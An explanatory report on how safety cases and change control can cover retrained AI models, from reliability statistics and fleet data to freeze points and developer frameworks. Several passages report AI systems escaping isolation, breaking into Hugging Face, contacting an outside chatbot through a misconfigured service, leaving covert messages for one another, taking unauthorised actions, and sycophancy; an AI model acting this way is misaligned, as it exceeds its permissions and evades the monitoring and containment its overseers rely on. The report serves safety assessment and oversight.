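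The problem is worse without a regulator. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes software that automatically blocks a release if a model falls short of the developer's own policy. In one example, a chatbot must score above 0.95 for resisting attempts to get around its safety training. This would stop a hurried team from skipping a test, which is useful when a company releases new models every week, but it provides no evidence that 0.95 is high enough.

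The hardest cases are failures that nobody planned for. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did well in the company's standard tests, so it would have passed a change control plan built on them. Reports from users may also miss such failures. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's adverse event database does not capture gradual loss of performance, because such a loss is not a reportable event.

A full review might also miss a failure that the plan's tests miss, because reviewers rely largely on the developer's tests, but a reviewer can ask about something those tests don't cover. A manufacturer can also limit the damage from an unexpected failure by releasing an update to a few sites first and keeping the old version available. The FDA asks whether a plan includes criteria for going back to an earlier version.

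Regulators can also reduce surprises by approving only narrow changes, but narrow plans are less useful. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that makers of innovative devices often cannot foresee, when they apply, what they will change. This may be one reason so few manufacturers have a plan.

Changes to devices built on language models will be harder to approve in advance, because users can ask these devices almost anything and developers increasingly use other language models to grade the answers. A 2026 FDA discussion paper suggests testing such devices against benchmarks again after a modification, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). The discussion paper does not say what evidence a manufacturer needs when an AI judge has selected the change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical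 evaluation in those cases. This would slow updates, but a model that developers have tuned to score well with an AI judge needs a test graded by other means.

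## How much of the old evidence still counts for a retrained model?

A change control plan lets a developer release a new version without applying for approval again, but the developer still has to show that the version is safe. On the strictest view, no evidence from the old version counts. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, accepts a record of past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. A retrained model has different weights, so under this rule it cannot rely on the old version's record.

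### The price of starting again

Suppose the regulator also limits false alarms from the runway network, because a false alarm could make pilots abandon a safe landing. It allows at most one false alarm per 10,000 landings on a clear runway.

If the true false alarm rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clear landings in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The makers want 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. They therefore need enough landings that a network with exactly that rate would get through them all at most 5% of the time:

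0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

As a rule of thumb, the number of landings needed for 95% confidence is three divided by the claimed false alarm rate, which here is about 30,000 landings without a false alarm. For 99% confidence, the makers need about 46,000. If one false alarm occurs, they need about 47,400 landings for 95% confidence. Even a network ten times better than required has a one in four chance of sounding a false alarm within 30,000 landings.

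The calculation assumes that the landings are typical of those in service and independent of one another. Thirty landings on the same runway in one afternoon provide much less evidence than thirty independent landings. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a more cautious calculation for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent.

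If 50 aircraft carry the network and each makes six clear landings a day, 30,000 landings take 100 days. If the makers retrained the network every month, each version would complete about 9,000 landings before being replaced, enough to support a claim of only 1 in 3,000. Giving every version 30,000 landings would take 360,000 landings a year, and the fleet makes about 110,000.

They could avoid this by recording 30,000 landings once and running every new version on the recordings. That works for an alarm, because it does not steer the aircraft. It works much less well for software that drives a car, because a new version may brake where the old one did not, and from then on the recording no longer shows what the car would have seen. Even recordings are not enough for very low failure rates. A claim of one failure in a billion would take three billion trials, and according to *Software Reliability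 and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 itself recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by testing.

### Counting the old version's record

Salako and colleagues consider the identical-system rule too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability, but it rarely does. The old record is therefore still relevant, but less than before, and it is hard to decide how much less.

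*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to calculate how much of the evidence for an old system counts for its replacement. The method is Bayesian, which means an assessor states beliefs as probabilities and updates them as evidence comes in. One example is a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, replaced by a new one that does the same job in the same plant. The assessor states how confident they are that the old system's failure rate is below some level, and how confident they are that the new system is no worse than the old. The calculation then uses the worst case consistent with those two judgements.

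Suppose version 1 of the runway network has made 46,000 clear landings without a false alarm, so the makers are 99% confident that its false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 10,000. They are also 90% confident that version 2 is no worse. Subtracting the 1% and 10% doubts from 100% leaves them at least 89% confident that version 2 meets the same limit. In the worst case, it only just meets it. In the remaining 11%, version 2 could have any false-alarm rate, and before any tests the method assumes that it gives a false alarm on every landing.

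Clean landings soon rule that out. After 1,000 of them, the worst remaining case is a failure rate of about 1 in 875, which is high enough to matter but low enough that the network would have a 32% chance of completing all 1,000 without a failure. A network with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a 90% chance. The clean landings therefore reduce the 11% doubt to about 4%, which makes the expected failure rate about 1 in 7,000. The table gives the worst-case expected rate for this and other cases.

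| Clean landings by version 2 | 90% confident it is no worse | 50% confident it is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 2 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 340 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 9,600 | 1 in 7,800 |

The fleet makes 1,000 landings in less than four days. Without the old record, those landings would support a claim of only about 1 in 330 at 95% confidence. This is not strictly comparable with the expected rate calculated using the old record, since an expected rate is a weaker claim than a 95% limit, but the old record clearly helps.

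However many clean landings version 2 makes, the expected failure rate never falls below 1 in 10,000, because the makers have never said that version 1 might be better than that. If their confidence in the improvement did not exceed their doubt about version 1, the method would give no guarantee. Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor can get below such a floor by assigning some probability to the old system having no faults. That may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system, but hardly for a neural network.

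They also warn against using beliefs about the old system as the starting beliefs about the new one. This is too optimistic even if the new system is certain to be no worse. Suppose the old system is equally likely to fail 1 time in 10 or 1 time in 10,000, and the new system passes 100 tests without a failure. Under the old beliefs, these results all but rule out a rate of 1 in 10, giving an expected failure rate of about 1 in 9,700. But if the old system failed 1 time in 10, the new one might have improved only to 1 in 100. A system with that failure rate passes 100 tests more than a third of the time, and allowing for this possibility raises the expected rate to about 1 in 360.

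A cautious assessor can need more tests when counting the old evidence than when starting again. In one of their examples, an assessor who is 90% confident in the improvement needs 100,000 failure-free tests to support a claim that the ordinary calculation, at 99% confidence, supports after about 40,000. With complete confidence in the improvement, 100,000 tests support a claim that would otherwise need about 175,000.

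Salako and colleagues extended the method to a self-driving car moving to a new city. A short record in the old city increased the number of fatality-free miles the car needed in the new one. A longer record reduced it, sometimes to zero, and an enormous one increased it again. This happened because their specified beliefs allowed for a car that was extremely safe in the old city but slightly too dangerous in the new one, and a superb record in the old city made that combination more likely. They concede that readers will rightly object to this result, and advise assessors who get one like it to look for knowledge they have forgotten to include.

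For retrained models, the weak point is the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Salako and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on how often similar past changes made things worse. The makers of the runway network might have been 90% confident in version 2 because of its better detection rate. They would have been wrong about false alarms, because version 2 gives everything a higher score and mistakes a streak of tyre rubber for an obstacle.

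### Testing both versions on the same cases

The makers can measure such a change by running both versions on the same images. The difference in miss rate then depends only on the images where the versions disagree. In the harder test, version 2 corrected 300 misses and made 200 new ones (its negative flips), so its miss rate was 1 percentage point lower, with a standard error of 0.22 points. If the makers had tested each version on a different set of images, they would have needed about 17,000 per version for the same precision, instead of the same 10,000 for both.

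A paired test reduces the number of images needed by more when the two versions behave more alike. If retraining had corrected 30 misses and caused 20 new ones, a paired test would have needed about a twentieth as many images as separate tests. The number of images needed therefore depends partly on how much the model's behaviour changed. Engineers want change control to link testing to behaviour in this way, and they cannot do that by counting altered weights.

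A paired test also reduces labelling, because the makers can run both versions on unlabelled recordings and have people check only the landings where just one version sounds the alarm. Version 2's false alarm rate cannot be higher than version 1's rate plus the rate of false alarms that only version 2 raises. If version 2 raises no false alarms of its own in 30,000 recorded landings, the makers can take version 1's rate of 1 in 10,000, add 1 in 10,000 for the difference, and claim a rate of at most 2 in 10,000 with about 94% confidence. The old record counts in full here, but measuring the difference still took 30,000 landings, so for rare failures pairing reduces labelling more than it reduces the number of trials.

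Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, measured how often a comparison of old and new versions goes wrong. They repeatedly retrained a simulated two-armed robot to put a peg in a hole. Before each release, a program ran the old and new versions for 30 fresh episodes each and accepted the new one if its average reward was no more than 10% lower. The researchers deliberately damaged 12 candidates by adding random noise to their weights. The program rejected all 12, which was almost inevitable because the noise reduced their reward by between 16% and 36%. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged candidates, with a rate of zero in two of the four runs and 50% in another. Some of these may really have been worse, since ordinary training can also make performance worse.

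They also tried releasing every version and restoring the previous one if the reward fell more than 15% below its recent level. This caught 9 of the 12 sabotaged versions and never restored a version unnecessarily, but it missed all three sabotaged versions in one run, and by design it ignores any loss smaller than 15%. Checking before release was the better policy, although 30 episodes are very few for a safety decision, since even 30 without a failure would only support a claim that the failure rate is no more than about one in ten.

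### Replaying the old model's evidence

Replaying old evidence can mislead when the old model helped to choose it. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that operate desktop software in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*. Each agent used small programs, called skills, that let the model zoom in on parts of the screen before it clicked. A skill that helps one model can hinder another, so its owner should check it again when the model changes. A full check takes two to four requests to the model per task. The researchers tried a check that needed fewer requests, in which the new model picked where to click using the zoomed pictures the old model had chosen. They tested changes from Claude Haiku to Claude Sonnet and from Sonnet to Claude Opus.

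On most tasks, the new model's click on the old pictures agreed with its unaided click and was not far from the old model's click. For those tasks, replay was accurate to within about 2 percentage points across all skills together, but it was much less reliable for any single skill. Replay failed mainly on the 4% to 18% of tasks where none of the old model's zoomed pictures contained the target. It underestimated the new model on those tasks because it limited the model to those pictures. The new model clicked correctly at most 9% of the time in replay, but 21% to 45% of the time when it chose its own pictures.

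The makers of the runway alarm could make the opposite error. If the aircraft saved pictures only when version 1 sounded the alarm, the recordings would contain none of the obstacles that version 1 missed. Replaying them would not show how version 2 compares with version 1 on those obstacles.

The experiment did not settle whether replay is good enough, because no skill detectably changed from helpful to harmful when the model changed, and rechecking is meant to catch that kind of change. Under those conditions, replay alone did at least as well as policies that also used a limited budget for fresh tests of each skill, and in three of four settings keeping the old decisions gave the best possible result. Zhang and colleagues sensibly decline to recommend replay as a general rule.

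Full retesting also led to mistakes. In one setting, the researchers retested every skill on one group of applications and used the results to decide which skills to keep for other applications. The agent scored 4 points lower than with every skill switched off. They also found that the same model got a different result on up to 10% of tasks when it repeated them, while two different models differed on up to 17%. Much of what looks like a change between versions may therefore be chance, so a paired test of a model with random outputs needs several runs of each version.

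### Redoing only the affected parts

Engineers can also limit the work by building the safety case in modules, one for each part of the system, joined by contracts. Each contract states what a part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold. For example, the runway camera's contract might guarantee a sharp image within a certain range of brightness. The network's contract would assume such an image and guarantee 99% detection. The alarm's contract would assume that a score above 0.3 means an obstacle, and guarantee that the alarm sounds within a fifth of a second.

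If version 2 keeps the network's contract, the evidence for the camera and the alarm remains valid, and the makers redo only the network's module. This works only if the contract covers everything that other parts rely on. Version 2 would satisfy a contract that required only a score between 0 and 1, but the alarm would then sound for tyre rubber. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) therefore want contracts to specify an output's meaning, its uncertainty and the conditions in which it is reliable, as well as its format. They would version the contracts along with the model and its training data.

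In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the evidence further by giving each component a separate guarantee for each situation, such as rain at night with a strong wind. Data collected in service changes only the guarantees for situations in which it may have arisen. When they applied this method to a network that detects people and vehicles in driving images, it exposed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate had hidden. They have so far tested it only on individual components, not on a chain of them. The method would show the makers of the runway system how little they know about snow, but the counts for every situation would still have been collected with version 1's weights, and retraining for snow could also change the results on dry tarmac.

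Combining reliability estimates for the modules into one for the whole system is also hard. Popov notes in *Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems* that a full Bayesian calculation requires the assessor to specify how the failures of different components depend on one another, and these dependencies are often counterintuitive. If glare blinds both the camera and the pilots, multiplying their separate failure rates gives far too low an estimate of how often both fail together.

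### Transfer assurance

Researchers at the University of York want new assurance work to be proportionate to the change. They had already developed AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a safety case for a machine learning component. In 2023, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues proposed repeating only part of AMLAS after retraining, in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. They took the idea from transfer learning, in which developers keep most of a network fixed and retrain a few layers.

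Under this proposal, the developer sets up a monitor for each assumption in the original safety case that might stop being true. When a monitor is triggered, or the developer wants to improve the model, people assess which parts of the case are affected. They may find that restricting the model's use is enough and leave the model itself unchanged. If they do retrain it, they plan the retraining and the new assurance work together, so that the retraining leaves as much of the old case intact as possible.

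Applied to version 2 of the runway network, the six stages might come out like this:

| AMLAS stage | Work needed for version 2 |
|---|---|
| Safety scoping | None, if the aircraft and its use stay the same |
| Requirements | None, since the 99% requirement has not changed |
| Data | Check the snow images and their labels; keep the evidence for the old images |
| Model learning | Record and justify the new training run |
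| Verification | Repeat in full |
| Deployment | Check the alarm threshold and the monitors; keep most of the hardware tests |

This would save a good deal of work, because collecting and labelling images is expensive, but the saving does not extend to verification, because the old results describe a different network. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no strategy yet for partly assuring a model that learns in increments. Keeping layers fixed does not solve this, since retraining even the last layer alone can cause many negative flips. For now, transfer assurance is a sound way to decide which documents to reopen, but it does not help decide how much to retest.

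### How a test set wears out

All of these methods take less work if the makers can keep using one set of test cases, but each use makes the set a little less trustworthy. Suppose a model passes with at most 100 misses in 10,000 images, and a retrained version has a true miss rate of 1.2%. It should fail, and it has only about a 3% chance of passing by luck. If the makers test 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. Versions trained on similar images make similar mistakes, which lowers that figure. Even honest makers can submit a version that should have failed if they keep retraining until one passes.

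The test set loses value as evidence faster if the developers look at the images their network missed. They will naturally collect more training images like those, and the next version will improve more on the test than in service.

One remedy is to require more evidence at the start. If the developers plan to use one set of recorded landings for 12 monthly versions, they can divide the 5% risk of a wrong approval between the 12 tests. Each version then needs about 55,000 landings without a false alarm instead of 30,000. That is enough only if earlier results do not influence later versions. If the developers react to the results but see only "pass" or "fail", the first version can lead to two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and so on, for a total of 4,095 over the year. Dividing the 5% risk between all of them raises the requirement to about 113,000 landings, which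 is less than a third of the 360,000 needed for 12 tests that each use new recordings.

The arithmetic holds only if the developers have no access to the recordings. Developers need to see failures to correct them, so the makers should keep one set of recordings for developers to study and another, sealed, for acceptance, and regularly replace part of the sealed set because airports change. Another method, published by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2015, adds a little random noise to the reported scores so that developers learn less about the particular test cases and can use them more often.

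To seal the applications, Zhang and colleagues fixed their own decisions before running any model on them. They also recorded a digital fingerprint of the files so that a later alteration would show. But they reran 14 failed requests after computing the sealed results, which they report as a departure from their plan.

Repeated use may wear out a test set more slowly in practice than the worst case suggests. In 2019, researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that developers had used for years to compare image recognition models. The models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed, and the researchers attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images. This is more reassuring for someone choosing between models than for a safety case, which depends on the score itself.

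### What a fleet's mileage shows

Companies with many vehicles on the road have another source of evidence, but their totals usually combine the records of successive software versions. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271 million miles by the end of June 2026. The company calculates that they were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*), a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. The reduction for serious crashes is 95%, according to *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (Carscoops, 2026).

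An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general picture. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This is strong evidence that the software Waymo has used over the years was, on average, much safer than human drivers where it operated.

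The average is much weaker evidence about the version now on the road. If the latest version in the total had driven 5 million of the 271 million miles at twice the usual rate of injury crashes, it would have added three or four more crashes to the 185, and the headline figure would still have rounded to 82%. The total includes no data from versions released since June.

Pooling also hides differences between cities. In the insurance institute's study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). If Waymo moved more of its cars to San Francisco, its overall figure would probably get worse without any change to the software.

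Fatal crashes are so rare that even Waymo's entire mileage is too small to settle whether its cars have no more of them than human drivers. American drivers have about 1.09 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a 2013 figure that Salako and colleagues use. By the rule of three, a company would need about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, and no company can repeat such a test for every update. Waymo's mileage would fall just short of that even if it all came from a single version and included no fatal crashes.

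The total is better evidence about how Waymo develops and checks its software. If dozens of successive versions have all been safe, the next one probably will be too, and an assessor using Littlewood and colleagues' method could reasonably start with high confidence that it is no worse. But Waymo would have to publish crashes and miles for each version to support that confidence, because the average can look good even if one version was poor.

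Waymo could learn more by running the old and new versions at the same time in the same cities, which would remove differences in weather and traffic. At Waymo's average injury-crash rate, each version would have to drive about 26 million miles, nearly a tenth of the total its cars had driven by June, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in injury crashes. Waymo could detect a problem sooner by tracking hard braking and near misses, which happen much more often, provided that they rise and fall with injury crashes.

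## At which points can a frontier AI model be frozen for a safety case?

Unlike Waymo's software, whose versions all drive a taxi, a frontier model has no single job, and its weights change for months before anyone outside the company uses it. During training, developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and could freeze any of them. Deciding which checkpoints need a safety case is harder, because a developer knows little about an early checkpoint and may already be using a late one.

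Training has two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. In post-training, the developer uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn this base model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with other software. The developer's staff usually start using the model before the public does. The developer could freeze the model at six points in this process.

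| Freeze point | What the developer can fix | What is still unknown | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | The data, the training plan and the containment | What the model will be able to do | Whether to start |
| End of pretraining | The base model's weights | Which abilities post-training will bring out | How closely to guard the weights, and whether to go on |
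| After post-training | The weights of a candidate for use | How it behaves on long tasks with real tools | Whether to keep it, retrain it or drop it |
| Before staff use | The weights, plus the tools and permissions staff will give it | Failures that appear only in real work | Whether to let it out of isolation |
| Before public release | The whole product and its terms of access | What millions of users, some of them hostile, will try | Whether to release it, and to whom |
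| Each later update | The new version and a list of what differs | Which old behaviours have changed | Whether to release it or keep the old version |

### Before and during training

Anthropic stopped at the first of these points in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed five principles for AI legislation and described steps the company had already taken towards them. One step was to postpone pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). The company also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on more capable models.

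Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay is much like a hold point at a nuclear site, except that the company decides when to end it.

Anthropic had used a firmer condition a few months earlier, after Claude took unauthorised actions. It paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before going back to its old job. A written criterion is a better basis for a hold than a general sense of progress because someone else can check whether the team met it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model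 over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to go further and block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match.

Once training starts, the model changes too quickly for anyone to write a safety case about a single version. The developer can still freeze the environment in which the model trains, including its isolation from other computers, permissions, monitoring and shutdown mechanisms. OpenAI has been moving towards safety cases of this kind. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls a safety case an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard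 to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review to enter the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The fullest press account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access, behind three layers of barriers, and has teams of its strongest models look for ways through them.

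Two escapes led to these rules. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. On 20 September, an agent working on a training task exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

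OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a job stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet. Detection is now the slow step. If it took as long as it did in September, a model could still be online for a quarter of an hour.

A safety case for training therefore covers a changing model in a fixed enclosure. Adelard similarly advised Britain's nuclear regulator to rest the case on simple equipment around the network. But a model in training, unlike a cooling valve, may get better at defeating its safety device, so the case needs a stated limit on capability, such as the first checkpoint to pass a given hacking test. The developer has to test checkpoints often enough to notice when one reaches that limit.

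### The finished model

At the end of pretraining, the developer can find out roughly what the base model knows, but not how an assistant built from it will behave. That is enough to decide how well to protect the weights, because anyone who stole them could do the post-training themselves.

After post-training, the developer has a candidate it can test properly. But as Lee and colleagues point out, people discover a model's capabilities instead of specifying them, and a different prompt or a little fine-tuning can bring out behaviour that earlier tests missed. So although success on a test shows that the model has an ability, failure may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way.

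A developer's estimate of what a model can do may keep rising after the model's weights are frozen. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach Critical, the company's highest level of cybersecurity capability. After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that it did. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

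### Staff use

OpenAI describes the move from research to staff use as a major change in risk, though it is easy to overlook because the model stays inside the company. A model in staff use can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of earlier work in Codex, its programming tool.

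Those tests can miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited staff use, none of which the existing evaluations had caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company takes this as support for releasing models gradually. A safety case written before staff use also lacks some of the best evidence, so it should permit only a small trial at first.

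Some models never get past this stage. In August, Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than its best released model, and the company had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A company that wrote safety cases only for releases would not write one for such a model.

Staff can also use a new model to build the next one. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic now waits 14 days before allowing this. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026), the wait is an experiment, and Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

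The wait adds evidence only if the company tests the model during it, though even without testing it slows things down, which is part of Amodei's aim. Suppose staff give the model 5,000 closely watched tasks a day, of the kind it will later do, and see no serious failure. By the rule of three, 14 days of this would support a claim of at most one serious failure in about 23,000 tasks, and 90 days would support a claim of at most one in 150,000. The model also needs to stay frozen during the wait. If the company retrains it on day 10, the first ten days of results apply to the old version and the count should start again.

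### Public release and later updates

Before a public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and re-examines the alerts its monitors raised during staff use. It publishes the results in a system card and has outsiders test its most capable models. After release, it relies more on investigating misuse because it can then compare activity across many accounts.

A developer can also stop before general release. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security can keep up. A pause at this point prevents public misuse but does little about what a model might do inside the company.

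Each update after release needs the same decision again. The developer should also keep the previous version ready to restore, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all models it releases or has in significant internal use for at least as long as the company exists. It can therefore bring back an old model or test it again, but a quick rollback also depends on keeping the rest of the old system.

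### What the baseline has to contain

What a model can do and whom it can harm depend on more than its weights. To illustrate the scope of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues describe an imaginary model with a trillion weights, including how the developer trained it, that anyone with a free account can use it, and that an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to a member of staff. If the developer published the weights, the safety case would fail even if the weights stayed the same, because the AI assistant could no longer monitor how people used the model.

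A usable baseline for a frontier model would list at least these items:

- the weights, and the settings the servers use to run them
- the system prompt, which the developer can edit for every user at once
- the tools the model can use, and its permissions for each, such as reading email but not sending it
- the safeguards, including the filters that block dangerous requests, their thresholds, and how quickly staff answer an alert
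- the access terms, including who may use the model, how much, and whether customers can fine-tune it
- the software around the model, including its memory, how long it may reason, and how many copies work together

The last item matters more than it used to. OpenAI says its researchers sometimes run models in larger arrangements than the public gets, such as 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A safety case based on tests of one agent would provide little evidence about 10,000. In July, OpenAI's agents also found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store when they were supposed to be isolated.

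Access terms can differ between groups of users. OpenAI offers stronger cyber capabilities to vetted defenders through its Daybreak programme, and has a similar programme for the life sciences. Each programme needs its own entry in the baseline, because the safety argument for vetted users depends on the vetting.

Safeguards are hard to freeze because when attackers find a new way past a filter, the developer needs to fix it within hours, and waiting for a full review would leave the gap open. A safety case could let the developer tighten a filter immediately but require a review before loosening one, similar to the FDA's change control plans on a smaller scale. Tightening a filter would still require tests, because a tighter filter can block security engineers who are trying to repair a flaw.

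### Version names that move

Companies that build on a frontier model usually access it over the internet, specifying the model by name in their code. Some names include a date and refer to one fixed version. Others are aliases, which the supplier can point at a newer version. In October 2024, for example, OpenAI moved its alias "gpt-4o" from a version dated May to one dated August. Customers who used the alias got different weights without changing their code.

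For a safety case, the customer should use the model's dated name and treat a move to a newer one as a change. The supplier may still alter its filters or servers behind the same name. It will also eventually retire the version, and the customer will then have to move whether or not the new evidence is ready. A careful customer would therefore ask the supplier for notice of changes and keep a set of tests to run on every new version, running a few of them each day to check for unannounced changes.

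### Which changes should a safety case cover?

Buhl and colleagues would have the safety case itself allow for improvement after release. In their sketch, the extra training can use up to around 10% of the computing power used for pretraining. The fine-tuning with which Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o malicious would be too small to exceed this limit or the EU's one-third threshold.

That seems to make the allowance far too generous, but it suits the sketch's argument that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. If that is true, a small retraining that makes the model malicious does not break the case. The allowance stops working when a model can do serious harm and the case depends on its good behaviour or its safeguards. Astra has reached that point in cybersecurity. For such a model, any retraining should be the trigger, followed by tests of behaviour, and the amount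 of computing power hardly matters.

Lee and colleagues propose linking the claims in a safety case to live measurements. Software would update the case after each round of design or testing, other software would help an outside body check it, and a registry would keep every approved version. This would deal with the stale references that make impact analysis laborious. But a case that updates automatically will always look current, even if nobody has considered whether its argument still holds.

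Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), researchers in safety engineering and law at the University of York, make a more basic criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They object that AI safety cases mostly start after development, when the developer tests a finished model and argues that it found nothing wrong. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they take the system out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout the design, and bird-strike tests are only part of the evidence. For a frontier model, such decisions might include changing pretraining to limit what the model learns about chemical and biological weapons, or considering before training whether a new architecture would make its reasoning harder to read.

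Feakins and colleagues also object to a separate safety case for pretraining, which other researchers had suggested, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. They are right that the argument should not be split, but a single safety case can still have several freeze points. A reactor vendor in Britain writes one safety case and extends it at each step, with a frozen reference for each. A frontier developer could do the same, adding the evidence from each stage to one case. OpenAI's guidelines for training partly address the criticism, since they call for an argument while the developer can still change the model.

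### Triggers in company frameworks

Leading developers publish frameworks that state when they will retest a model or add safeguards. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power, which also counts improvements in method, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. Both companies have since rewritten their frameworks. Such thresholds are easy to check, and the time limits catch gains that take little computing power. The thresholds trigger tests for new abilities, but a model can become less trustworthy without becoming more capable.

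The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the High capability level, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are sufficient, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

This arrangement ran into trouble in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. The framework's strongest trigger had never applied at that point, because OpenAI did not designate its first Critical model, Astra, until September. OpenAI responded by pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also planned to revise the framework to connect safeguards across training and deployment,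 as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports. That revision is overdue if a model below the top level can already do damage while the company is testing it.

### Duties to report a changed model

Two sets of public rules require developers to update their reports when a model changes. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter writes a report for each model with systemic risk, explaining why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to think this justification no longer holds, for example after more post-training, access to new tools, a serious incident, or a change in how people use the model. If the company is making the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing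 the change. It must normally update the reports for its most capable models every six months anyway.

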